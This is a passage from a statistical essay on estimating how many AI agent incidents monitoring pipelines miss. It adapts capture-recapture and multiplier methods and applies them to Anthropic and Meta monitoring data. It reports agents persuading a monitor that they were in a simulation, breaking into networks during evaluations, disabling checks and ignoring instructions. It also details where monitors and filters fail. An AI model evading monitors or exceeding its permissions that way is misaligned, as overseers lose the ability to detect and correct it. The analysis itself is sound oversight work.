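Doctors and laboratories had reported 206 cases that year, so the multiplier is about 12. The same calculation for the Southern region gives 2,308 cases, compared with 1,372 reported, for a multiplier of 1.7. Olsen and colleagues applied these multipliers to the cases reported in 2021.

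| Adult cases in 2021 | Central | Southern |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 593 | 3,411 |
| Main estimate (antibodies last 10 years) | 7,207 | 5,739 |
| Antibodies last 5 years | 14,414 | 11,477 |
| Antibodies last 20 years | 3,604 | 3,411 |

Central reported less than a fifth as many cases as Southern, but its estimate is 26% higher whether antibodies are assumed to last five years or ten. Central's estimate varies fourfold with the assumed duration, but Southern's changes by the same factor, so the percentage difference between them stays the same.

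If the duration is twenty years, the lead shrinks to 6% only because Olsen and colleagues never let a multiplier fall below 1. The formula gives 1,154 cases in Southern for 2011, fewer than the 1,372 that doctors and laboratories reported. Unless many of those reports were wrong, twenty years is too long. Even ten years may be too long, because the main estimates for two other regions are also below the reported counts.

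The ranking depends more on the age of the multipliers. In 2011, the statistics captured about 8% of Central's cases. If that share had risen to just over 10% by 2021, with no change in Southern, Southern would have had more actual cases than Central. Reported cases in Central almost tripled over the decade, and Olsen and colleagues say they cannot determine whether reporting habits stayed the same. The survey is good evidence that differences in reporting explain most of the nearly sixfold gap in reported cases, but much weaker evidence that Central had more actual cases.

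A multiplier is also valid only for the kind of count it was derived from. Central's multiplier of 12 applies to reports from doctors and laboratories combined. For laboratory reports alone, the multiplier is 36.

### Four stages in a monitor of AI agents

A company that monitors its AI agents can lose an incident at four stages. The monitor may not read the transcript, may read it without flagging the incident, or may flag it only for a second filter to discard the flag. Finally, a human reviewer may wrongly dismiss it. Lack of coverage is like under-ascertainment, and the other three losses are like under-reporting. Provided that reviewers remove all the false alarms,

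estimated incidents = confirmed incidents / (coverage × first-stage recall × share the filter keeps × share the reviewers confirm)

Each of these shares is a fraction of only the incidents that reached that stage, and each can differ by category, just as first-stage recall differs between kinds of misbehaviour. Here is an invented example with two categories.

| | Disabled checks: share kept | Incidents left | Accidental deletions: share kept | Incidents left |
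|---|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | – | 46 | – | 100 |
| Monitor reads the transcript | 0.9 | 42 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Monitor flags the incident | 0.8 | 33 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Filter keeps the flag | 0.9 | 30 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Reviewer confirms it | 1.0 | 30 | 0.6 | 6 |

The company sees only the last row, where disabled checks outnumber accidental deletions by 5 to 1. The pipeline captures 64.8% of disabled checks, so the 30 confirmed cases represent about 46 actual cases. It captures only 6% of accidental deletions, so the 6 confirmed cases represent 100.

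The table can also help the company decide what to fix. Gaps in coverage account for 50 lost deletions and the filter for only 10, but eliminating either loss would double confirmed deletions from 6 to 12. Loosening the filter may be much cheaper than extending the monitoring, although it would send reviewers more false alarms.

The corrected counts are less certain than they look. For the shares the company measures on test incidents, the relative errors combine roughly as follows:

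(relative error)² ≈ (1 − overall capture) / confirmed incidents + sum over stages of (1 − share) / (share × number of test incidents)

Suppose the company measured every share on 20 incidents of the relevant kind. The 95% intervals are then about 32 to 67 disabled checks and 31 to 327 accidental deletions. The ratio between them could be anywhere from 1.6 disabled checks per deletion to 7.5 deletions per disabled check. The raw ratio of 5 to 1 is clearly wrong, but the company can't yet tell which category is more common.

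### Losses in Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic's April 2026 report describes a pipeline with these four stages and gives some idea of the losses at each. Coverage was partial, and it depended on when in a transcript an incident happened, because each exchange that the main monitor sampled normally included the conversation so far. At the 25% sampling rate for the most common software, and if the sampling was independent, the monitor had a 96% chance of seeing an incident that ten more eligible exchanges followed, but only a 25% chance if the incident came in the last one. (A separate monitor read every response with extended reasoning from this software and passed its flags on, which gave some incidents a second chance.)

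The second stage discards 95% of the first-stage flags, most of them probably false alarms. Anthropic tested whether it also loses real incidents by inserting five transcripts from an internal attack exercise into a day's traffic, and the second stage kept four. That suggests a multiplier of 1.25 for this stage, but with only five transcripts, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 3.5.

The test also covered only deliberate attacks. The first stage flagged both of Mythos Preview's accidental mass deletions of computing jobs, but the second stage, which focused on high-risk misconduct, probably dropped them. If that focus was the reason, a multiplier of 1.25 is far too low for accidents. Chance could also explain why both were dropped. If the second stage had dropped three of the seven transcripts at random, both deletions would be among the three about one time in seven.

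Anthropic says it regularly updates the second-stage filters without checking the effect on recall, so even a precise multiplier would soon be out of date. Anthropic did not run a similar test of the second stage on the other monitor's flags.

Limited human review may also hold down the count of confirmed incidents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, reviewers still read only about 50 agent runs a week. If they always read the 50 most worrying runs, a sharp rise in incidents could leave the confirmed count almost unchanged. A multiplier from a quiet month would then be too low for a busy one. Disease outbreaks tend to have the opposite effect, because publicity makes patients more likely to see a doctor and doctors more likely to test them.

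### When one stage affects another

The formula fails if a company tests each stage separately and the same kinds of incident tend to get lost at both. Suppose half of all incidents are plain and half are disguised, and both the monitor and the filter catch 90% of the plain ones and 10% of the disguised ones. Tested separately on this mix, each stage has a recall of 50%, which suggests that together they catch 25%. They actually catch 81% of the plain incidents and 1% of the disguised ones, or 41% overall. The company would therefore multiply its count by 4 instead of 2.4.

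This is plausible for AI monitors, because a second model may receive the same misleading text as the first. Anthropic's first-stage monitor accepted Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation, and a filter given the same reasoning might well accept them too.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of accidents and 10% of deliberate acts, while the filter keeps 10% of accidents and 90% of deliberate acts. If the two kinds are equally common, each stage again has a recall of 50%, but only 9% of incidents get through both. The correct multiplier is 11, and a multiplier of 4 would give little more than a third of the true count.

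The best remedy is to insert test incidents at the start of the pipeline and count how many reach the end. If that isn't possible, the company should test each stage only on incidents that passed the previous stage. Either way, it needs separate results for each category of incident.

A company must also avoid correcting for the same loss twice. Suppose it measures the monitor's recall on incidents that staff reported, including some from transcripts the monitor never read. That recall already accounts for incidents missed because of incomplete coverage. If coverage is 50% and the company divides by coverage as well as recall, its estimate will be twice as high as it should be.

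### Records that no stage ever reads

No multiplier can correct for a stage that captures nothing. If the monitor reads none of the transcripts from one kind of work, the count for that work is zero however many incidents occur, and dividing zero by a capture rate of zero is undefined.

Anthropic needed a special search to find the break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity exercises, because its regular offline monitoring did not cover most evaluations. In July 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, the earliest from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

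The company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Even a perfect review of the original 141,006 runs could not have found this incident, and no audit of those runs would have shown that anything was missing.

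Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

This is much better evidence than the July search, mainly because it covers many more records. It also found all four known incidents, but that is weaker reassurance. Four out of four is compatible with a recall of about 47%, and the four incidents were similar, since all involved exercises from the same outside company. The first scan would also tend to miss serious incidents that left no sign of internet access, such as damage inside the company's own network, although it wasn't meant to find those.

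The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on these chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Any count of blocked requests from that period therefore leaves out the contractor chats. Scaling up the count from other users would assume that contractors made such requests at the same rate, which can't be checked from that count. Unless someone later samples the contractor chats, a table of incidents should list them as unmonitored, give the number of chats, and leave the incident count blank.

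## Estimating missed incidents from two or more monitors

A company that runs two monitors over the same records can compare what they find to estimate how many incidents both missed, which takes less work than auditing a sample. If each monitor finds 100 incidents and 90 of them are the same, the two together have probably missed few. If only 5 are the same, each monitor is probably catching a small part of a much larger number.

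Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They estimate the number of fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. Software engineers use the method to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection, and epidemiologists apply it to linked records, such as those of police and hospitals.

### The Lincoln–Petersen estimate

Suppose there are N real incidents. Monitor A finds a of them, monitor B finds b, and the two have m in common. A's recall is a/N, which nobody can calculate because N is unknown. But A also found m of B's b incidents. If B's incidents are no easier for A than the rest, m/b is another estimate of A's recall. Setting the two equal gives

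N = a × b / m

With 100 finds each, an overlap of 90 implies 111 incidents, and an overlap of 5 implies 2,000.

The formula has no answer when m is zero, and it tends to come out too high when m is small. In 1951 Douglas Chapman proposed a version for small counts that always gives an answer:

N = (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Both versions rest on four assumptions.

- Both monitors read the same records, so every incident has some chance of turning up in each list.
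- The analyst can tell when the two monitors have found the same incident. Overlooked matches make m too small and the estimate too high.
- Every find is a real incident. False alarms that only one monitor raises also make the estimate too high.
- An incident that A finds is no more and no less likely than the others to be among B's finds.

The last assumption can fail in either direction. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an attempt to count the citations in a mathematical text with two automatic searches, one for citations by label and one for citations by name. An author who has cited a result by label doesn't need to cite it by name too, so the overlap was small and the estimate was probably too high. With safety monitors, the main worry is that the estimate will be too low.

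### How uneven recall breaks the estimate

Two monitors that work entirely separately can still violate the last assumption if the same incidents are hard for both to detect. In this example, 150 incidents are easy to detect and 200 are hard.

| | True number | A finds | B finds | Both find | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 120 | 90 | 72 | 150 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1 | 200 |
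| Pooled | 350 | 140 | 100 | 73 | 192 |

The estimate is exactly right within each group, but pooling the groups reduces it to little more than half the true number. Nearly all the incidents B finds are easy ones, and A catches 80% of easy incidents, so A's recall appears to be 73% when it is really 40%. Together the monitors found 167 incidents and missed 183, but the pooled estimate of missed incidents is only 25.

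Apart from chance, the size of the error is

estimate / true number = (average recall of A × average recall of B) / average of (A's recall × B's recall)

Each average is over all incidents. If both monitors do well on the same incidents, the denominator is larger than the numerator and the estimate is too low. If B instead had a recall of 10% on the incidents that are easy for A and 80% on those that are hard for A, the estimate would be 875. If B's recall were the same for every incident, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the estimate would be right, no matter how much A's recall varied.

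The usual remedy is to estimate each group separately and add up the results. This method goes back to 1949, when C. Chandra Sekar and W. Edwards Deming compared official registers of births and deaths near Calcutta with a house-to-house survey. They recommended dividing the population into groups within which the chance of being recorded varied little. Analysts can't directly observe how hard an incident is to detect, so they have to group incidents by visible features, such as the kind of misbehaviour or the length of the transcript. Any remaining variation in detection rates within a group still lowers its estimate.

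### How much can rest on one overlap?

Splitting the data also leaves fewer overlaps in each group. The estimate for the hard incidents depends on a single incident that both monitors found. If there are 200 hard incidents and the monitors independently find 20 and 10 of them, the overlap averages one incident but varies by chance.

| Overlap | Probability | Lincoln–Petersen | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|
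| 0 | 34% | no answer | 230 |
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 115 |
| 2 | 20% | 100 | 76 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 67 or fewer | 57 or fewer |

Chapman's version varies less, but it averages only about 140 here, so it doesn't fix an estimate based on so little overlap. For an overlap of 1, an exact 95% interval runs from 49 incidents to about 7,900.

The pooled estimate looks far more trustworthy, but its interval, about 176 to 207, is well below the true value of 350. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without moving it toward the true value.

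### Three or more monitors

An analyst can't tell from the counts of only two monitors whether the monitors are independent, but a third monitor provides some evidence. Suppose monitor C finds half of the easy incidents and a tenth of the hard ones. The analyst would then see roughly these seven counts.

| Found by | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 36 |
| A and B only | 37 |
| A and C only | 26 |
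| B and C only | 10 |
| A only | 41 |
| B only | 17 |
| C only | 23 |
| None of them | unknown (really 160) |

A log-linear model describes the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms. There is one baseline term, one term for each monitor, and one for each pair of monitors that may tend to find the same incidents. That makes seven terms for seven counts, so nothing is left over for a term that involves all three monitors. The analyst has to assume it is zero, which means that A and B are as strongly associated among the incidents C found as among those C missed. The number that all three missed is then

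(ABC × A only × B only × C only) / (AB only × AC only × BC only)

or (36 × 41 × 17 × 23) / (37 × 26 × 10), which is 60. The estimated total is 250. A model that treats all three monitors as independent gives about 210, so allowing for pairs helps, but the answer is still 100 too low. The 95% interval for the missed incidents, about 20 to 180, does at least include the true 160.

Anne Chao's lower bound, published in 1987, asks less of the data. The incidents that only one monitor found are the most similar to those that none found, so the bound uses the number found exactly once (f₁) and exactly twice (f₂). For k monitors,

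incidents missed by all ≥ (k − 1)/k × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the example, f₁ is 81 and f₂ is 73, so the lower bound is 30 missed incidents. The real number is five times as high. The bound holds even if some incidents are much harder to find than others, but it assumes that the monitors are about equally good and don't influence each other. When their recalls differ, the bound can be slightly too high. For the easy incidents alone it is 7, but only 6 of those escaped all three monitors.

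### Estimating recall without reference labels

Latent class models are meant to avoid the human review that capture-recapture needs to remove false alarms. They treat the true status of each record as hidden and estimate the prevalence, recalls and false-alarm rates that best explain the pattern of flags. If the false-alarm rates are zero, the two-monitor version reduces to Lincoln–Petersen.

Estimating missed incidents requires at least as many independent facts as unknowns. Two monitors on one set of records provide three facts (the shares that only A flagged, only B flagged and both flagged), but there are five unknowns (one prevalence, two recalls and two false-alarm rates). In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter solved this by adding a second population with a different prevalence, which adds three facts and only one unknown if the monitors' error rates are the same in both populations.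 A third monitor on a single population also works, with seven facts and seven unknowns. In either case the monitors must be better than chance, because otherwise the data don't determine which of the model's two hidden classes is "incident".

A company could use transcripts from two teams, one of which has more frequent incidents with its agents. But the teams may also have different kinds of incidents, in which case recall differs between the teams and the method gives a wrong answer.

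The models also assume that the monitors' errors are independent given a record's true status. Suppose 10% of one team's transcripts and 2% of the other's contain an incident, but half of each team's incidents are so well disguised that both monitors flag them no more often than harmless transcripts. The model will fit the data perfectly with prevalences of 5% and 1%, because the flags don't distinguish disguised incidents from harmless transcripts. If a monitor catches 80% of the visible incidents and flags 5% of everything else, the model will estimate its recall at 80%, when its true recall is 42.5%.

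*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the same objection to methods of this type, which fail when models share errors.

### Do language models miss the same incidents?

The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built allow a direct test of the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. People labelled almost every transcript in the development set without seeing the scanners' output, so the true count is known. The set contained 32 cases in which an agent had access to the answer. Mohl and colleagues report that the GPT-5.4 scanner found 17 of these, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 scanner found 15, and together they found 20. Both scanners therefore found 12 of the same cases, and Lincoln–Petersen gives a total of 17 × 15 / 12, or about 21. This estimate implies that only one case was missed by both scanners, but the actual number was 12.

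The result is similar for unclear answer formats. One scanner found 4 of the 18 cases and the other found 11, including those 4. The estimated total is therefore 11, which implies that the two scanners together missed none.

Leaving the false alarms in would have made the first estimate too high instead of too low. The scanners raised 35 and 29 flags for access to the answer, with 16 in common, which gives an estimate of 63 cases, about twice the true number. False alarms seem to overlap much less than misses do. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), five models searched computer records for signs of an attack. They raised 350 distinct false alarms that came from only one or two models each, and 19 that came from four or more. Analysts should therefore remove false alarms before estimating the number of missed incidents.

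The misses of the two scanners have a correlation of about 0.5 for access to the answer, although the models come from different companies. For two monitors with the same recall r, whose misses have a correlation of ρ, the estimate is too low by the factor

r / (r + ρ × (1 − r))

Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 openly available models that judged whether simple claims were true. For readings of the models' internal activity, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. Here is how those values would affect an estimate if the true number of incidents were 100.

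| Recall of each monitor | Estimate, same family (ρ = 0.36) | Estimate, different families (ρ = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96 | 97 |
| 60% | 81 | 85 |
| 20% | 41 | 49 |

Choosing a monitor from another family helps a little, but recall matters more. The method does worst for categories that both monitors mostly miss, which are the ones that most need correction. Judging a short claim is a different task from reading a transcript, so the correlations themselves may not carry over.

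Adding many more models doesn't solve the problem either. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. Kohli also tried a weighted vote and the Dawid–Skene method, a latent class model for several raters, but they recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel lost through correlated errors.

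Log-linear models that allow for correlations between pairs of monitors may still underestimate how many incidents every monitor missed. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 language models the same mathematics problems. Every model failed on 5.2% of them, but a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, but the lower end of its 95% interval, 3.0%, is still above the prediction. The models apparently all fail on some problems for a common reason, which pairwise correlations don't capture. A kind of misbehaviour that no current model recognises would likewise be missing from every monitor's list.

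Better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Higher recall would still improve the estimates, as the table shows, unless the errors also became more correlated.

An analyst who suspects shared blind spots can state how strong they would have to be. The odds ratio between two monitors is 1 if they are independent and higher if they tend to find the same incidents. For any assumed odds ratio,

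incidents missed by both = odds ratio × (found by A only × found by B only) / found by both

For access to the answer, monitor A alone found 5 cases, monitor B alone found 3, and both found 12, so an odds ratio of 1 implies about one missed case. The true number missed was 12, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 9.6. Allowing odds ratios from 1 to 10 would have given a range of about 21 to 33 total cases, which reflects the uncertainty much better than the usual interval of roughly 20 to 24.

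### Sources that fail in different ways

The best test so far of capture-recapture on AI agents concerns actions missing from their logs. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system that kept an exact count of actions. Two logs recorded the agents' calls as they happened, each through a relay program that Theodoro shut down and restarted during the run. The third source was the system's final state, such as changed records and sent messages, which lacked any action that a later one had overwritten or undone. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions appeared in none of the three sources.

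| Sources compared | Runs in which the 95% interval contained the true count |
|---|---|
| The two logs of calls | 10 of 277 |
| Either log of calls, and the final state | 269 of 277 |

The two logs lost the same actions because their relays went down together, so the estimate based on them was about 54 actions too low in runs of 316 to 353. The other estimate treats the two logs as a single source and compares that with the final state. It amounts to a log-linear model with one pair term, for the two logs. An overwritten record has nothing to do with a failed relay, and the odds ratio that would have made the estimate exact was between 0.83 and 1.29 in half of the runs. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly delays on the laptop that ran the test. Counting all of them as failures gives 269 of 300.)

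This is one test system, and Theodoro chose how it would lose records. In simulations, the same approach failed when the loss was uneven. When the loss was raised by a fifth for actions that the final state couldn't show, the intervals contained the true count in only 19% of trials and were hardly any wider than before. On one set of tasks, the interval contained the true count in 95% of trials when Theodoro matched records by exact identifiers, but in 40% when the matching was based on what the action did. Matching is harder for transcript monitors, because two monitors may describe one incident differently or flag different passages of it.

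System logs complement a transcript monitor well for detecting misbehaviour, because a record of network connections or changed settings doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its conduct. The argument that persuaded Anthropic's monitor in the Mythos 5 incident would not have affected such a record. But logs help only with incidents that leave a mark on the system, and a false claim of success may leave none. A blatant attack may also stand out in both sources.

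Users and staff report incidents after seeing the consequences of an agent's work. Evidence from software bugs suggests that people find different things than AI agents do. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects had fixed, and asked AI agents to search the same code. Other models found only 5% of the bugs that nine runs of one model had all missed, compared with 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found. In a typical category of bug, two runs of the same model overlapped 6.3 times as much as a run did with the maintainers' fixes.

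The choice of partner can therefore change the estimate about sixfold. One run reported 2,774 bugs and found 7.6% of the bugs the maintainers had fixed, which by Lincoln–Petersen implies a total of about 36,500 bugs. Comparing two runs of the same model would give roughly a sixth of that. The lower estimate is almost certainly too low, and the higher one may well be too high because agents and maintainers tend to look for different kinds of bug and some of the agents' findings were wrong.

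User reports can also make the estimate of missed incidents too low, because people and monitors both notice obvious cases. The reports are not independent of the monitor if staff see its flags before deciding what to report. They also don't help with incidents that no source can detect. Gibbons and colleagues make this point about linked health records, which can identify patients whom one register missed but not people who never sought care.

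Reading randomly chosen transcripts comes nearest to independence, because every incident has the same chance of selection, however easy it is for the monitor to catch. In the example with 350 incidents, a reader who caught a random fifth of each kind would find 70. Monitor A would have found 28 of those, so the estimate would be 140 × 70 / 28 = 350, which is the true total. Readers do overlook subtle incidents, so their recall is not completely even, but the larger problem is how much they have to read. An audit that samples flagged and unflagged transcripts separately makes better use of the same hours and doesn't need a second monitor.

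## Comparing periods, models and monitor versions

People who read incident statistics usually want to know whether this year is safer than last year, or whether a new AI model misbehaves less than the old one. A difference between two measured rates can reflect a real difference in safety, but it can also come entirely from the measurement.

### Equal and unequal error rates

Suppose one monitor reads the transcripts of two models, and its recall r and false-alarm rate f are the same for both. Each flag rate is then f + θ × (r − f), where θ is the model's true rate. Subtracting one flag rate from the other removes the false alarms that both share, and leaves

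observed difference = true difference × (r − f)

The factor r − f equals recall + specificity − 1, the J of the Rogan–Gladen formula. If recall is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 5.4 points. The measured difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign if the monitor is better than chance.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends choosing the judge with the highest J. In 75% of the paper's simulations, this rule picked the judge that best ranked five models, compared with 68% for choosing by accuracy. But the true rates in those simulations ranged from 1% to 50%, and for rare incidents the rule can pick the wrong judge. In one of the paper's examples, judge A has a recall of 0.25 and a specificity of 0.975, while judge B has a recall of 0.20 and raises no false alarms. A has the higher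 J. If two models have true rates of 2% and 3%, A reports 2.95% and 3.18%, and B reports 0.4% and 0.6%. A's difference is slightly larger, but because of its false alarms, A needs nearly five times as many records to distinguish that difference from chance.

Unequal recall can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the monitor raises no false alarms and catches 90% of one model's incidents but only 50% of the other's. True incident rates of 2% and 3% then appear as 1.8% and 1.5%, so the worse model looks better.

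Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a general formula. Each group has a signed error,

signed error = false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) − miss rate × prevalence

and the observed difference is wrong by the difference between the two signed errors. Here these are −0.2 and −1.5 points, which turns a true difference of −1 point into an observed +0.3.

Crayton also measured such an error. Six language models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and then received follow-up prompts, some neutral and some pressing for an answer. An automatic scorer marked the responses that made unsupported claims. Its F1 score was 0.92 overall, but its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% depending on the prompt. With only 48 responses per prompt, these rates are imprecise, and a statistical test could not rule out that they were equal.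 Better evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under each prompt.

| Increase in unsupported claims over the neutral prompt | Automatic scorer | Reference labels | 95% interval for reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses confidence in the model's knowledge | 9.3 points | 2.3 points | −3.2 to 7.8 |
| User also insists that the thing exists and wants a direct answer | 11.3 points | 7.0 points | 2.1 to 11.8 |

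Most of the apparent effect of the milder prompt came from the scorer's errors. The reference labels came from another language model, not from people, but a third model also gave an effect of 2.3 points. For the stronger prompt, the third model gave an effect of 10.7 points, close to the automatic scorer's figure, so the scorer's error is less certain for that prompt.

### The rise in Anthropic's flag rate

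Anthropic's flag rate on internal traffic rose from 0.3% to 1% while both the monitor and the traffic changed. This table gives three possible explanations. The recalls of 70% and 93% come from one of the company's artificial tests of the two monitor versions, but the true rates and false-alarm rates are invented.

| | True rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 0.02% | 70% | 0.29% | 0.3% |
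| Later, if the agents behave the same | 0.02% | 93% | 0.98% | 1% |
| Later, if the agents behave better | 0.01% | 93% | 0.99% | 1% |
| Later, if the monitor's error rates are unchanged | 1.02% | 70% | 0.29% | 1% |

Incidents could have halved or become fifty times as common.

Higher recall can't explain much of the rise in the flag rate unless the old version's recall was very low. Even if every flag were correct, it would have to be 30% or less for better recall alone to more than triple the flag rate. The old version caught far more than that on most of Anthropic's tests, though not on the hardest attacks or on some very long transcripts. An increase in false alarms could easily explain the rise, because seven more per thousand harmless exchanges would be enough, and most of the flags are probably false alarms anyway. This is the most likely explanation, but the published figures don't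 show how much of the rise it accounts for.

Running each version on the other period's traffic would provide the two missing figures. The 0.8% and 0.4% below are invented.

| | Early traffic | Later traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| New monitor | 0.8% | 1% |

If the monitor changes first (down the first column, then across the bottom row), the new monitor adds 0.5 points and the new traffic adds 0.2. If the traffic changes first (across the top row, then down the second column), the traffic adds 0.1 points and the monitor adds 0.6. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the change in traffic has a larger effect under the new monitor. *Beyond survivorship bias* (Dunn and Beltran, 2026) describes the same ambiguity in models that predict drug safety. A company can avoid choosing arbitrarily between the splits by publishing all four figures.

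The monitor has since changed again. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in April and now runs on Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, so a flag rate from August would come from a third version.

### Two Claude models at Meta

Comparisons between AI models have the same weakness even when the monitor doesn't change. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that detects when a coding agent goes off course and sends it instructions to correct itself. The researchers used language-model classifiers to compare how often two Claude models, Opus and Sonnet, misbehaved in real work at the company. The last column below shows the ratio of Opus recall to Sonnet recall that would produce the difference if the true rates were equal and there were no false alarms.

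| Share of transcripts flagged | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Recall ratio that would explain the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 18.69% | 13.19% | 0.71 |
| Made changes nobody requested | 6.55% | 5.20% | 0.79 |
| Infinite loops | 2.18% | 3.59% | 1.65 |
| Failed tool calls | 10.99% | 11.08% | 1.01 |

Nanda and colleagues conclude that Opus improved on the first two kinds of misbehaviour and got worse at loops. All three differences are statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the conclusion also assumes that the classifiers have similar error rates on both models. The researchers don't test this assumption. They required the classifiers to have a precision of at least 80% but don't report recall, either overall or for each model.

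If precision met the required 80% for each model, correct flags for ignored instructions cover at least 15.0% of Sonnet's transcripts and at most 13.2% of Opus's, so false alarms can't explain that difference. A similar calculation rules them out for loops. For unrequested changes, the two bounds are almost equal (5.24% and 5.20%).

Unequal recall could still explain any of the differences. Opus might ignore instructions in subtler ways that the monitor misses more often, which would make it look more obedient than it is. The increase in loops is easier to believe, because a classifier can detect an agent repeating the same action. But the paper doesn't report how tasks were divided between the models. Opus might loop more often because engineers gave it harder jobs, even if it would do better than Sonnet on the same work.

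An audit would need relatively few transcripts because the misbehaviour is so common. Suppose the monitor's recall for ignored instructions is 80% for Sonnet and 56% for Opus, which would explain the whole difference. About 6% of Sonnet's unflagged transcripts and 12% of Opus's would then contain a case the monitor missed. Reviewers who read 350 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts from each model would have about an 80% chance of detecting that gap.

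Random allocation would address the difference in tasks but not necessarily the difference in recall. In a separate experiment, Nanda and colleagues randomly chose which transcripts received Wink's corrections. The detector found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks with corrections and 18.6% without. The tasks should be comparable, but the corrected transcripts also contain Wink's instructions, which could affect how the detector classifies what follows. In a larger randomised test, Wink reduced the share of failed tool calls by 4.2%. This measure is narrower but probably depends less on a classifier.

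### Replacing a monitor without breaking the trend

A company that wants to replace its monitor and keep a usable trend can proceed as follows.

1. Before the change, save a random sample of old records, along with the old monitor's flags and exact settings.
2. Run the new monitor on the saved records.
3. Run both versions on the same new records for long enough to cover the usual range of work.
4. Have reviewers check samples of the records that both versions flagged, that only one flagged and that neither flagged.
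5. Repeat the audit in every later period, even if the monitor stays the same.

Step 2 depends on what the company kept. The setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers for contractors' chats also stopped the logging of flags, but the company still had the transcripts, so it could run Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that the contractors and its own teams had sent in those eleven months. The Next Web reports that Sonnet flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This count isn't comparable with the classifiers' counts for other users, because a different monitor produced it. A fair comparison would require running Sonnet on the other users' chats too.

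Short retention periods limit how much past data a company can recheck with a new monitor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic could then run a new monitor on only the last month of those records, unless it had set a sample aside.

Running the new monitor on old records can also make the past look worse relative to the present. If developers tuned the monitor on last year's incidents, its recall will probably be higher for last year's records than for this year's, so incidents can seem to have declined even if they haven't. Excluding those incidents from the comparison helps, but the monitor may still catch a larger share of similar ones.

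Running both monitor versions in parallel (step 3) gives a factor for linking the old series to the new one. Suppose both versions scan 100,000 transcripts and reviewers check every flag.

| | Flags | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 250 | 200 |
| Old version only | 50 | 10 |
| New version only | 750 | 150 |

The old version caught 210 incidents and the new one caught 350, so the company should multiply old confirmed counts by 350/210, or 1.67, before comparing them with new ones. The ratio of raw flags is 3.3, twice as high, because the new version raises more false alarms. Each category needs its own factor, since the new version may have improved much more on one kind of misbehaviour than on another.

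Parallel running can't reveal a loss of recall that affects both versions. If agents start to misbehave in ways that neither version detects, both counts will fall. Only new human labels on unflagged records can show this. Reviewers' standards can also change, so it helps to mix some of last year's records into this year's audit, without telling the reviewers, and compare the new labels on those records with the old ones.

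Repeated audits have to be large because a comparison between two audits includes the errors of both. If each audit measures recall to within 10 points, the change in recall is known only to within about 14 points. Crayton tried to correct the comparison between the stronger and neutral prompts using separate error rates, each estimated from 48 responses. The estimated difference fell from 11.3 points to 3.2, but its interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the 300 matched cases directly gave a much narrower interval, so auditors comparing two models should give them the same tasks where possible.

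### Standardising to a fixed mix

When two models can't be given the same tasks, the analyst can standardise their rates by calculating a rate for each type of task and averaging these rates with the same weights for both models. The results show what the models' rates would be if they had the same mix of tasks. Suppose engineers use model A mostly for short tasks and model B mostly for long ones. For both models, the monitor's recall is 0.8 on short tasks and 0.5 on long ones, and reviewers have removed the false alarms.

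| | Short tasks | Long tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A's work | 80% | 20% | 100% |
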